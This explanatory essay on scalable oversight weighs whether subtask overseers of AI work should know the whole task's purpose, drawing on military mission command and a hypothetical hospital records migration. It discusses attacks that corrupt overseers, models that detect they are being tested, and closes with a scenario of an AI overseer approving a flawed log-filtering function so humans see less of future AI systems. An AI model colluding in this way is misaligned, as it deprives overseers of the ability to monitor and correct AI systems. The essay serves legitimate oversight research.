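# Should the overseers of subtasks be told the purpose of the whole task?

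## How a task is split among overseers and what they can be told

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, looks at what the stronger system (the *overseen system*) has produced, then approves, rejects or scores it. When the work is too large for one overseer, a common proposal is to split it into pieces and give each piece its own *subtask overseer*.

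Each subtask overseer has to see its piece and know the *criteria*, the explicit tests that the piece must pass. It is much less clear whether the overseer should also know the purpose of the whole task. The *principal*, the person or body who wants the task done, could state that purpose in a sentence or two and send it to everyone. To understand the reasons for and against doing so, one needs to know how the task is split.

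### Why one reviewer is not enough

An AI system can now work through a long task on its own and produce more than one person can comfortably check. Reading work is usually quicker than doing it, but a reviewer may have ten such tasks waiting. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

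*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

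The remaining human reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. It looks as if reviewers could check only a fixed number of changes carefully and simply approved the rest. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that the measure misses many kinds of defect. The data also come from a single company with no limits on its AI budget.

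More hours would not fix everything, because a long task can call for several kinds of expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the premise that once AI systems surpass people, no single human expert can verify the work from end to end. A reviewer also cannot look at everything a long-running system did, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that overseers' screens must summarise goals, recent actions and pending decisions. Something other than the reviewer, quite possibly an AI system, then chooses what to leave out.

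### Splitting the task and adding up the verdicts

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into pieces that people or AI systems can do and check separately. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes dividing a task into subtasks, and dividing those further, until a human could reliably oversee each one. Its example is a 2021 project in which Wu and colleagues summarised entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. A person could check each step without having read the rest of the book.

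The result is a tree, with the whole task at the top and the smallest pieces at the bottom. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how humans could check the easier subtasks and pass their judgements up to the main task. They also point out that splitting a task does not remove the need for judgement, because experts will still disagree about some pieces. They think decomposition is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how far that holds for the research tasks they care about.

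Passing judgements up the tree requires a rule for combining them. The obvious rule, that the whole passes only if every piece passes, can often reject good work when there are many pieces. Suppose each overseer wrongly rejects good work with probability *f*, and the overseers err independently. With *n* pieces, a flawless whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 64% for fifty pieces and a false-alarm rate of 2%. A flaw confined to one piece still gets through whenever that piece's overseer misses it, because no one else checks that piece.

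*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows the first effect with real models. AI monitors judged a chain of reasoning one step at a time, and a single flag rejected the whole chain. The worst monitor, a small DeepSeek model, passed only 17.8% of the sound chains, while the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 96.7%. The set-up differs from a team of overseers because one monitor made all the decisions and could not see later steps in the chain, but flags accumulate in the same way.

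Under a softer rule, each overseer reports a probability, and an overseer higher up weighs the reports. This is harder when the reports are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, they are far less reassuring than ten independent papers, and someone who treats them as independent will be much too confident. The same is true of ten approvals from ten copies of one AI model.

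### A hospital moves its records

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is moving its patient records from an old system to a new one. The purpose is for emergency staff to be able to open any patient's record throughout the move. An AI system does the work, and the hospital splits the checking among overseers. One piece of the work exports the records, another compares the exported files with the originals, and others load the new system and switch it on. Another piece is a script that deletes the old copies after export.

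The deletion script must delete only files that the export has already copied, and it must log every deletion. Its overseer reads the code and sees that the script looks up each file in the list of exports before deleting it, then writes a line in the log. The script meets both criteria, so the overseer approves it.

The script, however, starts as soon as the export finishes, and the new system goes live two days later. During those two days, every record still exists, but only in an export file that no doctor can open. Someone arrives unconscious in the emergency department, and the staff cannot find out what drugs the patient is allergic to.

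A *blind overseer*, who sees only the piece and its criteria, makes no mistake in passing this script. An *informed overseer*, who also sees the purpose of the whole task, asks whether the emergency department can still open the record after this deletion. The script has a condition for "exported" but none for "available in the new system", and the informed overseer can see that gap in the code without knowing when the new system goes live. Reading more carefully would not reveal the missing requirement to the blind overseer, because an overseer cannot judge what its input does not contain. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) formalizes this limit for AI safety monitors.

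The example favors the informed overseer. If the hospital had added a third criterion, that the script deletes nothing until the new system is live, the blind overseer would also have caught the fault. So part of the disagreement is about how often the people who write criteria will miss something. An overseer one level up might also have compared the two dates. And although the informed overseer is able to see the fault, we would need experiments to find out whether overseers who know the purpose notice such faults in practice.

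### Overseers are not workers

There is plenty of practical advice on sharing context in a divided task, but nearly all of it concerns the *worker*, the AI system that does a subtask, not the overseer who judges it. In current designs, a main AI agent often gives subtasks to *subagents*, separate runs of a model that start with an empty memory and receive only the information the main agent writes in their brief.

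Designers of these systems disagree about how much to tell subagents. In *SearchSwarm*, a system for long web research, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) require the main agent to explain why each subtask matters to the overall question, what the agent has established so far and what it has ruled out. They report that subagents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the main agent already knew. *OneDayAgent* (2026) likewise keeps the user's original request as the overall intent that every subtask must serve. *Hermes* (2026) instead shows its subagents only the task that the delegating agent assigns, never the original problem. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists what a brief should contain, including the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the success criteria and when to stop, but does not list the purpose of the larger job.

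One drawback of fuller briefs is that they increase the total amount of text. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that subagents do not see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to repeat relevant information to each of them.

The SearchSwarm result does not show that overseers should be told the purpose of the whole task. The system scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, compared with 43.4 for its underlying model. But that gap reflects the whole design and a round of extra training, so it doesn't measure what the explanations contributed. The subagents were also workers, not overseers. A worker told to "find the founding date" has to make many small choices about where to look and when to give up, and knowing the purpose helps with all of them, whereas an overseer makes a single decision about a finished piece of work.

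The overseer also reads work by another party, which may have learned in training to produce whatever gets approval. A worker's job doesn't inherently involve such an opponent. So a finding that workers do better when told the purpose is a good reason to run the same test on overseers, but only weak evidence that they would do better too. The Claude Code handbook hints at this difference when it recommends a subagent with fresh context for "independent judgement" over one that inherits the conversation so far.

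A principal can decide separately what to tell the worker and what to tell the overseer. The hospital could tell the worker everything and the overseer nothing, or the reverse. A worker who knew that records must stay available might well have written a better deletion script. The overseer's knowledge would still matter, because the overseer is there for when the worker gets it wrong anyway.

### How much an overseer can know

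An overseer can be told only the criteria, everything there is to know, or something in between, and people who argue about "context" often have different amounts in mind. Four levels are enough to distinguish these amounts. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels above it.

| Rung | What the overseer receives | In the hospital case | What follows for the deletion script |
|---|---|---|---|
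| 1 | The piece and its criteria | The script and its two tests | The overseer approves it |
| 2 | The purpose of the task one level up | "We are clearing the old servers so that we can shut them down" | The overseer approves it, perhaps more gladly |
| 3 | The whole-task purpose | "Emergency staff can open any record throughout the move" | The overseer can see the missing condition |
| 4 | The full record of the work | The migration plan, the worker's logs and messages, the other pieces and their verdicts | The overseer can see the missing condition and the two-day gap, if it finds them |

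"Telling the overseer the purpose" means the third rung. The second rung is sometimes a sensible compromise, but in the hospital example it makes matters slightly worse. An overseer who knows only that the old servers have to go will think well of a script that empties them promptly, because the reason for caution is given only at the third rung.

Some researchers want to keep overseers on the first rung, or to show them even less. In *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought explored solving hard problems through small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". Proposals for low-bandwidth oversight limit an overseer to very small inputs, so that few possible inputs could mislead it.

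"Give the overseer more context" could mean the third rung, a statement of the task's purpose, or the fourth, the full record of the task. A statement of purpose is short, but the record of a task that took an AI system several days may run to thousands of pages. An overseer who has to read it all has the same workload as a lone reviewer, which decomposition was meant to reduce. The principal writes the purpose, whereas the overseen system writes most of the record, including its own explanation of its actions, and any sentence in it could sway the overseer's verdict. One can therefore consistently favour the third rung and oppose the fourth, and an experiment in which overseers read the whole record does not show what effect a two-sentence purpose would have.

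### The same choice in armies

Armies have argued for much longer about what to tell people who see only part of an operation. Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what result to achieve and why, and lets them choose the method. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) makes this the Army's official approach. *Detailed orders* prescribe the actions themselves, with their timing and limits, and leave subordinates little choice. *MCDP 6* (1996), the U.S. Marine Corps manual on command and control, places the two styles at opposite ends of a spectrum and expects no commander to rely purely on either. The *commander's intent* is a short statement in an order of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it, and advises that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too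 long. This statement is very close to a whole-task purpose on the third rung. But an officer who receives an order has to carry it out, so he is more a worker than an overseer. The armies' experience is relevant to oversight mainly when a subordinate has to judge whether an order still serves its purpose.

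## The case for telling every overseer the purpose

Armies have made the fullest case for telling people at every level what an operation is for, and much of that case also applies to overseers. "No plan can account for every possibility," the U.S. Army writes in *Mission Command*, and the person who discovers what the plan left out is often junior. If that person knows the purpose as well as the instructions, they can try to work out what the instructions would have been if their author had foreseen the problem, rather than having to either follow them as written or stop.

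### From Prussia to today's manuals

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers argued for decades about how to command large armies over wide areas. They came to accept that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Coleman (1991), in *Comprehension or Confusion*, gives much of the credit for the resulting system to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Railways let Moltke deploy his forces much further apart, which put them beyond his personal control.

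Moltke issued "general directives", which stated the purpose and left the method to the officer on the spot. He thought no plan was at all certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so subordinates had to understand an order's purpose well enough to achieve it even when they had to "act differently than laid down in that order". He warned that a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and gave himself more tasks than he could carry out.

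The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and the approach became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's field regulations gave similar advice by 1905, telling officers who could not foresee the circumstances to stress the objective and "leave open the means to be employed". The larger change came in the early 1980s. Coleman describes an April 1981 conference at which American generals who admired the German system decided to put an adaptation of it into the Army's next operations manual. Interest revived after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had failed to keep up with events. According to War on the Rocks, a 2012 white paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set off the revisions that ended with the Army's 2019 manual.

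U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), a draft from March, still lists that manual as the current edition. The Marine Corps uses older texts. Its library marks the 1996 manual on command and control as current, and when Breaking Defense (2023) reported on the series, the Corps had not updated *Warfighting*, the statement of its general philosophy, since introducing it. Doctrine for all the U.S. services, quoted in a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command, calls for "thorough understanding of the commander's intent at every level of command". NATO's definition, as quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, begins with "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", so the centre still controls what people are trying to achieve while giving up some control over how they act.

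### What a statement of intent contains

U.S. Army commanders can choose the format of their statement of intent. The purpose they give should be broader than the immediate reason for the unit's mission, and should explain why the operation matters to the aims of the headquarters above. Besides the purpose and the desired end, the statement may list *key tasks*, which the force as a whole must do, each with its own reason. Commanders write the statement themselves. William Slim, who led the British 14th Army in Burma, recalled that other people drafted all his orders but he always wrote the intention.

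For the hospital that is moving its patient records, a statement of intent might read:

> Emergency staff must be able to open any patient's record throughout the move. We will copy the records, check the copies, switch staff to the new system and then clear the old one. At the end, every record opens in the new system and the old servers are empty.

Every overseer could read this in under a minute. An overseer could spot the fault in the deletion script just from the second sentence, which puts clearing the old system after the switch. Key tasks can therefore partly serve as criteria, even for an overseer who doesn't think hard about the purpose.

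A statement like this is easy to write badly. Coleman complains that the Army's 1986 operations manual praised commander's intent throughout without defining it, and that a manual for staff officers linked it to the purpose of the mission in one place and to the method in another. The difference matters to overseers, who need to know what a plan is for to judge whether the plan is right. If the hospital's "purpose" had been "export the records, delete the old copies, load the new system", an overseer could have checked the script against that plan and approved it without noticing that the plan was wrong.

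Coleman also notes that German military writing distinguishes a commander's *intention*, the purpose of the force as a whole, from his *intentions*, the purposes of the tasks he gives to each part. Moltke expected every commander to act in line with the general intention, but he wanted each headquarters to hear only as much of its superior's intentions as it needed. An advocate of informed overseers can apply the same distinction. Every overseer learns why the hospital is moving its records, but the overseer of the deletion script need not learn the purpose of each of the other subtasks.

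### From unforeseen events to unforeseen faults

The military argument starts from the fact that events don't always follow the plan. A route turns out to be impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies faster than expected. Criteria have the same weakness as plans, because people usually write them before they have seen the work. The hospital's criteria covered wrong files and missing logs, but not the right files being deleted too early.

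When the plan fails, a subordinate usually sees it first. The U.S. Army argues that no commander knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with them all if he did. In a divided task, the subtask overseer may be the only one who examines a piece closely. The parallel is inexact, though, because an officer can see that a bridge is down, while a fault in one piece of work may be fully visible only beside another piece, like the two-day gap in the hospital's schedule.

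An overseer who may depart from an order needs a way to tell a good departure from a bad one. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to ask, before they depart from an order, whether the benefit outweighs the risk of putting the whole operation out of step, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. Its manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864, General Ulysses Grant wrote to General William Sherman that he meant all parts of the army to work together, and that Sherman's part was to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources, by whatever method Sherman chose. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant had not asked for this in the lines the manual quotes. Sherman could infer it from the purpose, because letting Johnston reinforce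 other fronts while Sherman slowly beat him would have defeated the point of the plan.

Knowing the purpose would also help an overseer judge which faults matter. Suppose the overseer of the deletion script notices two oddities that no criterion covers: the log uses a clumsy date format, and the deletions don't wait for the new system. An overseer who hasn't been told the purpose has little basis for ranking them and may mention both or neither. One who knows that emergency staff must always be able to open a record can ignore the date format and stop the script because it doesn't wait for the new system.

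Letting overseers use their judgement is also safer than letting soldiers use theirs, because an overseer can nearly always hold back a piece of work and ask about it. A junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters may have to act at once, and the U.S. Army tells subordinates who are in doubt to act if they can do so within the commander's intent. If an overseer's objection is mistaken, the work is somewhat delayed and someone has to spend time on the objection.

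However, the military version of the argument lets a subordinate who knows the purpose disregard an instruction that no longer serves it, which a principal may not want. By the same reasoning, an overseer might approve work that fails a criterion because the purpose seems safe. For example, it might pass a deletion script with no log on the grounds that emergency staff never read logs, but the hospital may need that log for reasons missing from the statement of intent. A more cautious policy would let overseers use the purpose to raise objections but never to excuse a failed criterion. This would give up some of the flexibility that armies value, but overseers could still object to problems that the criteria don't cover.

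### Two accounts of AI work

Overseers can manage well enough without knowing the purpose of the whole task when their subtask has a clear right answer. Bowkis and colleagues call such subtasks *crisp*, with proving a theorem as an example, and call subtasks on which experts will still disagree *fuzzy*. Their example of a fuzzy subtask in AI safety research is judging how relevant one experiment is to deciding whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody could judge that without knowing what the experiment was supposed to help decide. Overseers of fuzzy subtasks therefore need to be told the purpose, because it is part of the question they are answering.

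Bowkis and colleagues add that even tasks that look crisp involve judgement calls. An AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human researchers would not. A system might name a test file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the subject of the test to the model being tested. A checklist based on human researchers' usual mistakes would probably not cover file names. An overseer would at least have a reason to object to the name if they knew that the aim was to see how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

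This gives only limited support to the case for telling overseers the purpose. Bowkis and colleagues did not compare overseers who knew the purpose with overseers who didn't. They worry mainly about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and a reviewer who knows what an experiment is for can still misjudge how much it proves.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. In one example, the system cancels a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses. The subtask succeeds because this closes the budget gap. However, another tool that the company is keeping depends on the cancelled one and stops working properly. In another example, the system converts every contract to a monthly cost to make them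 easier to compare. The figures are correct, but the table doesn't show that one annual contract renews automatically next week, which is the deadline that prompted the review.

An overseer who knew the purpose might catch both. In the first case, someone who knows the company wants to save money without losing anything it relies on has reason to ask what else uses the cheap tool. In the second, someone who knows about the deadline will look for renewal dates and see that there are none.

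Ritchie and colleagues give two further examples where knowing the purpose would help an overseer less. In one, the AI system notices that most of a tool's activity comes from automated accounts, but then counts only human logins in its comparison, so a heavily used tool looks idle. In the other, a list of spending drawn from the finance workbook leaves out subscriptions that employees bought on their own cards. Neither omission is visible in the document itself. An informed overseer might think to ask about it, but would need other records to find the answer. Even in this small set of examples, overseers would need more information to catch some of the faults, rather than a better idea of the goal.

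These examples show how things can go wrong, but not how often. The study's measurements concern the AI system that does the work. After training on 363 office tasks, a model scored 5.8 percentage points higher on a software engineering test. Comparing its work before and after training, the researchers found that it had become better at keeping track of higher-level requirements during lower-level steps. They also mapped one successful office task as a tree of 53 goals, up to ten levels deep. In a tree like that, a requirement can be lost at many points on the way down, and an overseer near the bottom who knows only the goal one level up may have little idea of what the company wanted.

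An overseer who knows what the whole task is for may also recognise that a piece which looks harmless alone serves a harmful whole.

### Would better criteria do the same work?

An obvious reply is that the hospital should have written the missing criterion. Once somebody has thought of a criterion, writing it down is even better than stating the purpose, because a written criterion takes less judgement to apply and leaves less to argue about.

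Coleman quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who held that armies face uncertainty under both centralised and decentralised command, and that the two differ in which ranks have to deal with it. The same seems true of overseeing subtasks. A principal who relies on criteria alone has to imagine every serious fault in advance and, like Moltke's interfering commander, has more to do than one person can manage. A principal who shares the purpose leaves some of that work to overseers, who can look at the finished piece.

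The benefit of telling overseers the purpose depends on how many serious faults the criteria already cover. Suppose the criteria cover a share *c* of serious faults, overseers catch every fault the criteria cover, and an informed overseer notices an uncovered fault with probability *d*. Overseers who know the purpose then catch an extra (1 − *c*)*d* of all serious faults. If *d* is 30%, that is 1.5 more faults in every hundred when the criteria cover 95%, and 12 more when they cover only 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree sharply while each is right about the tasks it has in mind. A company whose business is moving patient records adds a criterion after every failure, so its list may be nearly complete after fifty hospitals. For a task nobody has done before, overseers have only the first list, which no earlier failures have improved.

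Informed overseers will catch more problems, but they will also sometimes object to things that don't matter. If that raised the false alarm rate on each of fifty pieces from 2% to 3%, and one rejection were enough to fail the whole task, the chance of rejecting flawless work would rise from about 64% to 78%.

One could instead write a very broad criterion, such as "nothing in this piece may stop emergency staff from opening a record". That would work, but it states the purpose of the whole task as a rule, so anyone who proposes it has accepted most of the case for informed overseers. Another option is to test the finished whole, as Ritchie and colleagues did in their training tasks, where a program checked the final result against several fixed criteria. A check at the end can catch a broken connection between two tools without any overseer knowing the purpose. But it comes too late if a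 script has already deleted the records, and whoever writes the check still has to anticipate the fault.

A simple rule can sometimes cover unforeseen situations without any explanation. Irion and Callison's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* presents Admiral Nelson's guidance before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 as a model of commander's intent. Nelson told his captains that none of them could go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. This is closer to a default action than to a statement of purpose, and a captain could have followed it without knowing anything about the wider war. The equivalent for an overseer would be "if anything surprises you, don't approve it". That is a good rule for both blind and informed overseers, but it would not have stopped the deletion script, because a blind overseer would find nothing surprising in it.

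### What else mission command requires

The second objection, which comes from the manuals themselves, is that commander's intent is only one of the seven principles the U.S. Army lists for mission command. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. Van Creveld's list, as Coleman reports it, is uniform thinking, reliable action and complete confidence between superiors and subordinates. The Germans built these up over generations, partly by teaching future staff officers the same doctrine at one war college. Coleman warned that an army that borrowed the method without this background could misapply it or fail outright.

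Subtask overseers have little of this background. An AI overseer may know a lot about hospitals in general but nothing about this one. The principal may have started using the model only last week. Copies of one model may think more uniformly than any officer corps, but they are also likely to misread the same statement in the same way.

The manuals partly answer this, because most of these conditions concern how much freedom a subordinate should have. The U.S. Army advises tighter control where risk is high, the law is unclear, or training and trust are lacking. It also varies control within an operation. The flight and landing of an air assault need precise coordination, for example, while the fighting on the ground afterwards needs a less detailed plan. Even under tight control, the Army expects subordinates to deal with unexpected problems and to pursue the commander's intent when their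 orders stop making sense, so they have to know that intent. A principal can therefore tell an overseer the purpose and still give it very little authority, perhaps only the power to hold a piece back and say why. Giving an overseer that power requires far less trust than giving a general an army.

Competence and shared understanding are harder to supply. An overseer who knows the purpose but understands little about hospital computing will raise poor objections and miss good ones. The U.S. Army also advises commanders to deliver their intent in person where they can, so that subordinates can clear up misunderstandings. An AI system given a few sentences at the top of its instructions has no such chance. Grant, who was at a distance from Sherman, asked him to send a plan as early as possible, and Sherman's answer let Grant see whether he had understood. A principal could likewise ask each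 overseer, before any work arrives, to list what it would refuse to approve and why. If the overseer of the deletion script left out "anything that makes a record unavailable", the hospital would know that the overseer had not understood its statement of purpose.

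## The case for telling overseers only their own piece

The U.S. Army manual that recommends mission command also describes the German armoured advance through the Ardennes forest to attack France in May 1940. There was little room to manoeuvre, so planners had drawn up march tables that fixed which units moved where and when. Some commanders found their routes too restrictive and departed from the plan, and each departure risked further trouble all along the column. On the second morning their superior, General von Kleist, blamed the problems mainly on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened to punish offenders with death if things got worse.

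Kleist's officers came from the army that had developed Auftragstaktik, which had trained them to act on the purpose behind an order. Their superiors wanted them to do this at the river Meuse a few days later, but in the forest it nearly wrecked the timetable.

### When armies tighten control

The U.S. Army's reasons for tight control include high risk, poor training, and the need for close timing, as when many units must breach a fortified line or cross a river together. A pursuit needs much less control. The U.S. Marine Corps generally prefers mission command but accepts that detailed control may be better for "certain procedural or technical tasks". A lot of subtask oversight fits that description, such as checking that a script writes a log entry for every deletion.

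When a deadline is close, an overseer can do harm by holding a piece back. Suppose the hospital stops all changes to its old records at midnight and must have the new system running by six. At three, an overseer notices that a few exported records have odd dates. The overseer has been told that emergency staff must be able to open every record, so they hold the export and ask about the dates. Nobody answers until eight. For two hours the day shift has no system in which to enter new prescriptions, which is worse for patients than a few odd dates. The overseer knew the purpose of the task but not its timetable. An overseer told only the criteria for the export would have checked it against them and let it through.

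An overseer's inexperience is another reason to tell them only their own piece, because someone who knows little about hospital computing can still apply a precise test. If a wrong guess about what endangers patients can stop the whole move, the hospital may prefer an overseer who applies the test instead of guessing.

However, these are mostly reasons to limit what subordinates may *do*. Kleist had not kept the aim of the campaign from his officers, and the U.S. Army criticises them for using initiative outside the limits of their commander's intent. The hospital could likewise tell its overseers the purpose and forbid them to hold anything that meets its criteria. But such a rule is hard to follow for someone who sees a reason to break it, as Kleist's threat suggests. Not telling overseers the purpose would prevent them from acting on a misreading of it.

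Secrecy is a reason to limit what people know, because each extra person who knows the plan could reveal it, for example if captured. According to a 1939 American manual that the U.S. Army still quotes, an order should contain everything the subordinate must know to carry out his mission, "but nothing more". The Army uses the line to support mission orders, so it evidently thinks a subordinate must know the purpose, but an overseer with a checklist may not need to.

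Principals also have secrets to protect. A company that is quietly planning to buy a rival might have an AI system study the rival's contracts and accounts, with dozens of overseers checking the results. Each overseer could verify a total without knowing why the company wanted it. Telling them all about the takeover would give them information that will move the rival's share price. The hospital has less to hide, but knowing which week it is moving its records would help a criminal who planned to hold them to ransom.

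### Pieces that anyone could pick up

Ought wanted machines to learn how people think a problem through, so it needed records of people doing it. It gave people small pieces for that reason, and secrecy had little to do with it.

Its project starts from a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Suppose that during those 15 minutes you could hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each by their own clocks, and that each copy had 100 assistants of its own. With these two layers of assistants, 10,101 people would put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, with none of them working for more than 15 minutes. Nearly all of them would have no time to learn what the original question was about.

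The AI version replaces the copies with trained models. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this procedure, called *iterated amplification*, for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. People and AI assistants solve easy subproblems, and their combined solutions are used to train a model on harder ones. That model can then assist in the next round.

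Small, self-contained pieces suit this kind of training because everything the person uses to answer is on the page, so the page and the answer together make a complete training example. If the answer also depended on a meeting the person attended last week, the model would see the answer without the reason for it. Self-contained pieces are also easy to copy and check. The hospital can give the same script and the same two tests to a second overseer, and if the verdicts differ, it knows the difference doesn't come from something only one of them had heard.

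This argument is good against unwritten background knowledge but weaker against a written purpose. The hospital can record a two-sentence statement of the purpose along with everything else and give it to both overseers. Doing so makes the overseers' training somewhat less reusable. "Does this script log every deletion?" comes up in thousands of projects, and an overseer trained on one project can answer it in the next. When the question includes a particular hospital's reasons for asking, it is less clear that earlier answers apply.

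### Overseers who read almost nothing

Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, also worried about what overseers might read. His *Universality and security amplification* defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument that persuades an overseer to sabotage the project.

Adding overseers helps less against an attack than against random lapses. If each overseer goes wrong one day in a million, two in a group will rarely go wrong at once, and the others can outvote one. But if an argument reliably corrupts an overseer, showing it to ten copies of that overseer corrupts all ten. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) describes how the corruption could spread. An outsider plants the corrupting text, or an overseer comes across it by chance. An overseer who reads it then passes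 it on to others in its reports, and adding overseers gives this more chances to start.

Christiano's proposed defence is what Saunders calls a *low-bandwidth overseer*. It may read only inputs from a limited set, small enough that people can search it for attacks beforehand. This limit applies to both the question it receives and the answers other overseers return. It can pass longer material to copies of itself, but it may not read that material.

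Christiano estimated how large the set could be by imagining the search. One person inventing a test input every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks deliberately would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which makes two million deliberate attempts equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random ones. He felt "pretty safe" with 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs, a hundred million, and "pretty unsafe" with 10<sup>30</sup>. He didn't know where between those sizes attacks would begin to appear. These are one researcher's guesses about a careful, well-briefed human, and nobody had run the search.

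Saunders worked out what the two sizes allow an overseer to read:

| Kind of input | About 10<sup>8</sup> possibilities | About 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in a simple greyscale image | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

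Ordinary English gets the larger allowance because it is predictable. After "emergency staff can open any", few words are likely to come next.

A purpose statement of normal length exceeds the safe size on its own, before the overseer has seen any of the script. Even a short one, "Emergency staff can open any record throughout the move", takes nine words and leaves room for only one word about the work. The fuller statement of intent that the hospital might write, with the order of the steps and the desired end, runs to 49 words. By Saunders's conversion, there are nearly 10<sup>39</sup> texts of that length, far beyond the size that Christiano already thought unsafe.

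Christiano also tried to define when splitting a question makes it simpler, and by his definition a shared purpose does harm even if it is short. He imagined generating questions at random. Half the time, the method is to make up a large question and then pick one of the *N* smaller questions that arise in answering it. If μ(*Q*) is the probability of getting question *Q* this way, its complexity is

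*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*)

so common questions are simple and rare ones complex. A smaller question that could have come from many large ones is common. It is certain to be simpler than the large question it actually came from if that large question accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all its possible sources. With 16 smaller questions, the threshold is one part in 32, so each of them has to throw away about five bits of information about the original.

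In other words, a piece is simpler than the whole only if someone who reads it can't guess the whole. "Does this script log every deletion?" easily meets this test, because many different tasks could include it. If we add that the hospital wants emergency staff to have every record throughout the move, the question could hardly have come from any other task. The piece is then no longer clearly simpler than the whole, so the argument that enough splitting leads to harmless questions no longer works. Christiano was sure his definition was not the right one and expected to improve on it, but any replacement would have to count a question as simpler when it reveals less about where it came from.

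The principal can reply to the word count that attackers can exploit only text they can influence. If the hospital writes its 49 words once and gives every overseer the same ones, the number of inputs the overseers might receive during this move doesn't grow. But the hospital would have to repeat the search for attacks with those words in place, because an argument that fails to persuade an overseer might work on one who has just read that lives depend on the records. That may be acceptable for a single large project, but it would be a heavy burden for a company that wants to approve an overseer once and use it for everything.

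The ten-word limit also excludes far more than the purpose. No useful deletion script fits into ten words, so an overseer who reads the whole script is already what Saunders calls a *high-bandwidth overseer*, someone with between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can. A true low-bandwidth overseer would answer questions like "does line 12 delete a file?" and leave others to combine the answers. Its inputs are so restricted that a list of its responses to every possible input could replace it. The overseers that companies employ already read hundreds of lines written by the overseen system, so two more sentences from the principal add little to the danger of attack. The purpose itself could still bias them, an effect that researchers have measured in reviewers given slanted context.

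### Making collusion harder

An AI overseer might not need an attack to go wrong. It might want the same thing as the system it oversees.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system build the software that will monitor its next generation of models. One piece is a function that discards uninteresting log entries, and another AI system checks it. The function has a small flaw: it discards some entries it should keep. An overseer that knows only what the function should do has no particular reason to let the flaw pass. But if the overseer is told that the function will help determine what humans can see of future AI systems, and it would prefer them to see less, it knows that approving the flawed function would serve that preference.

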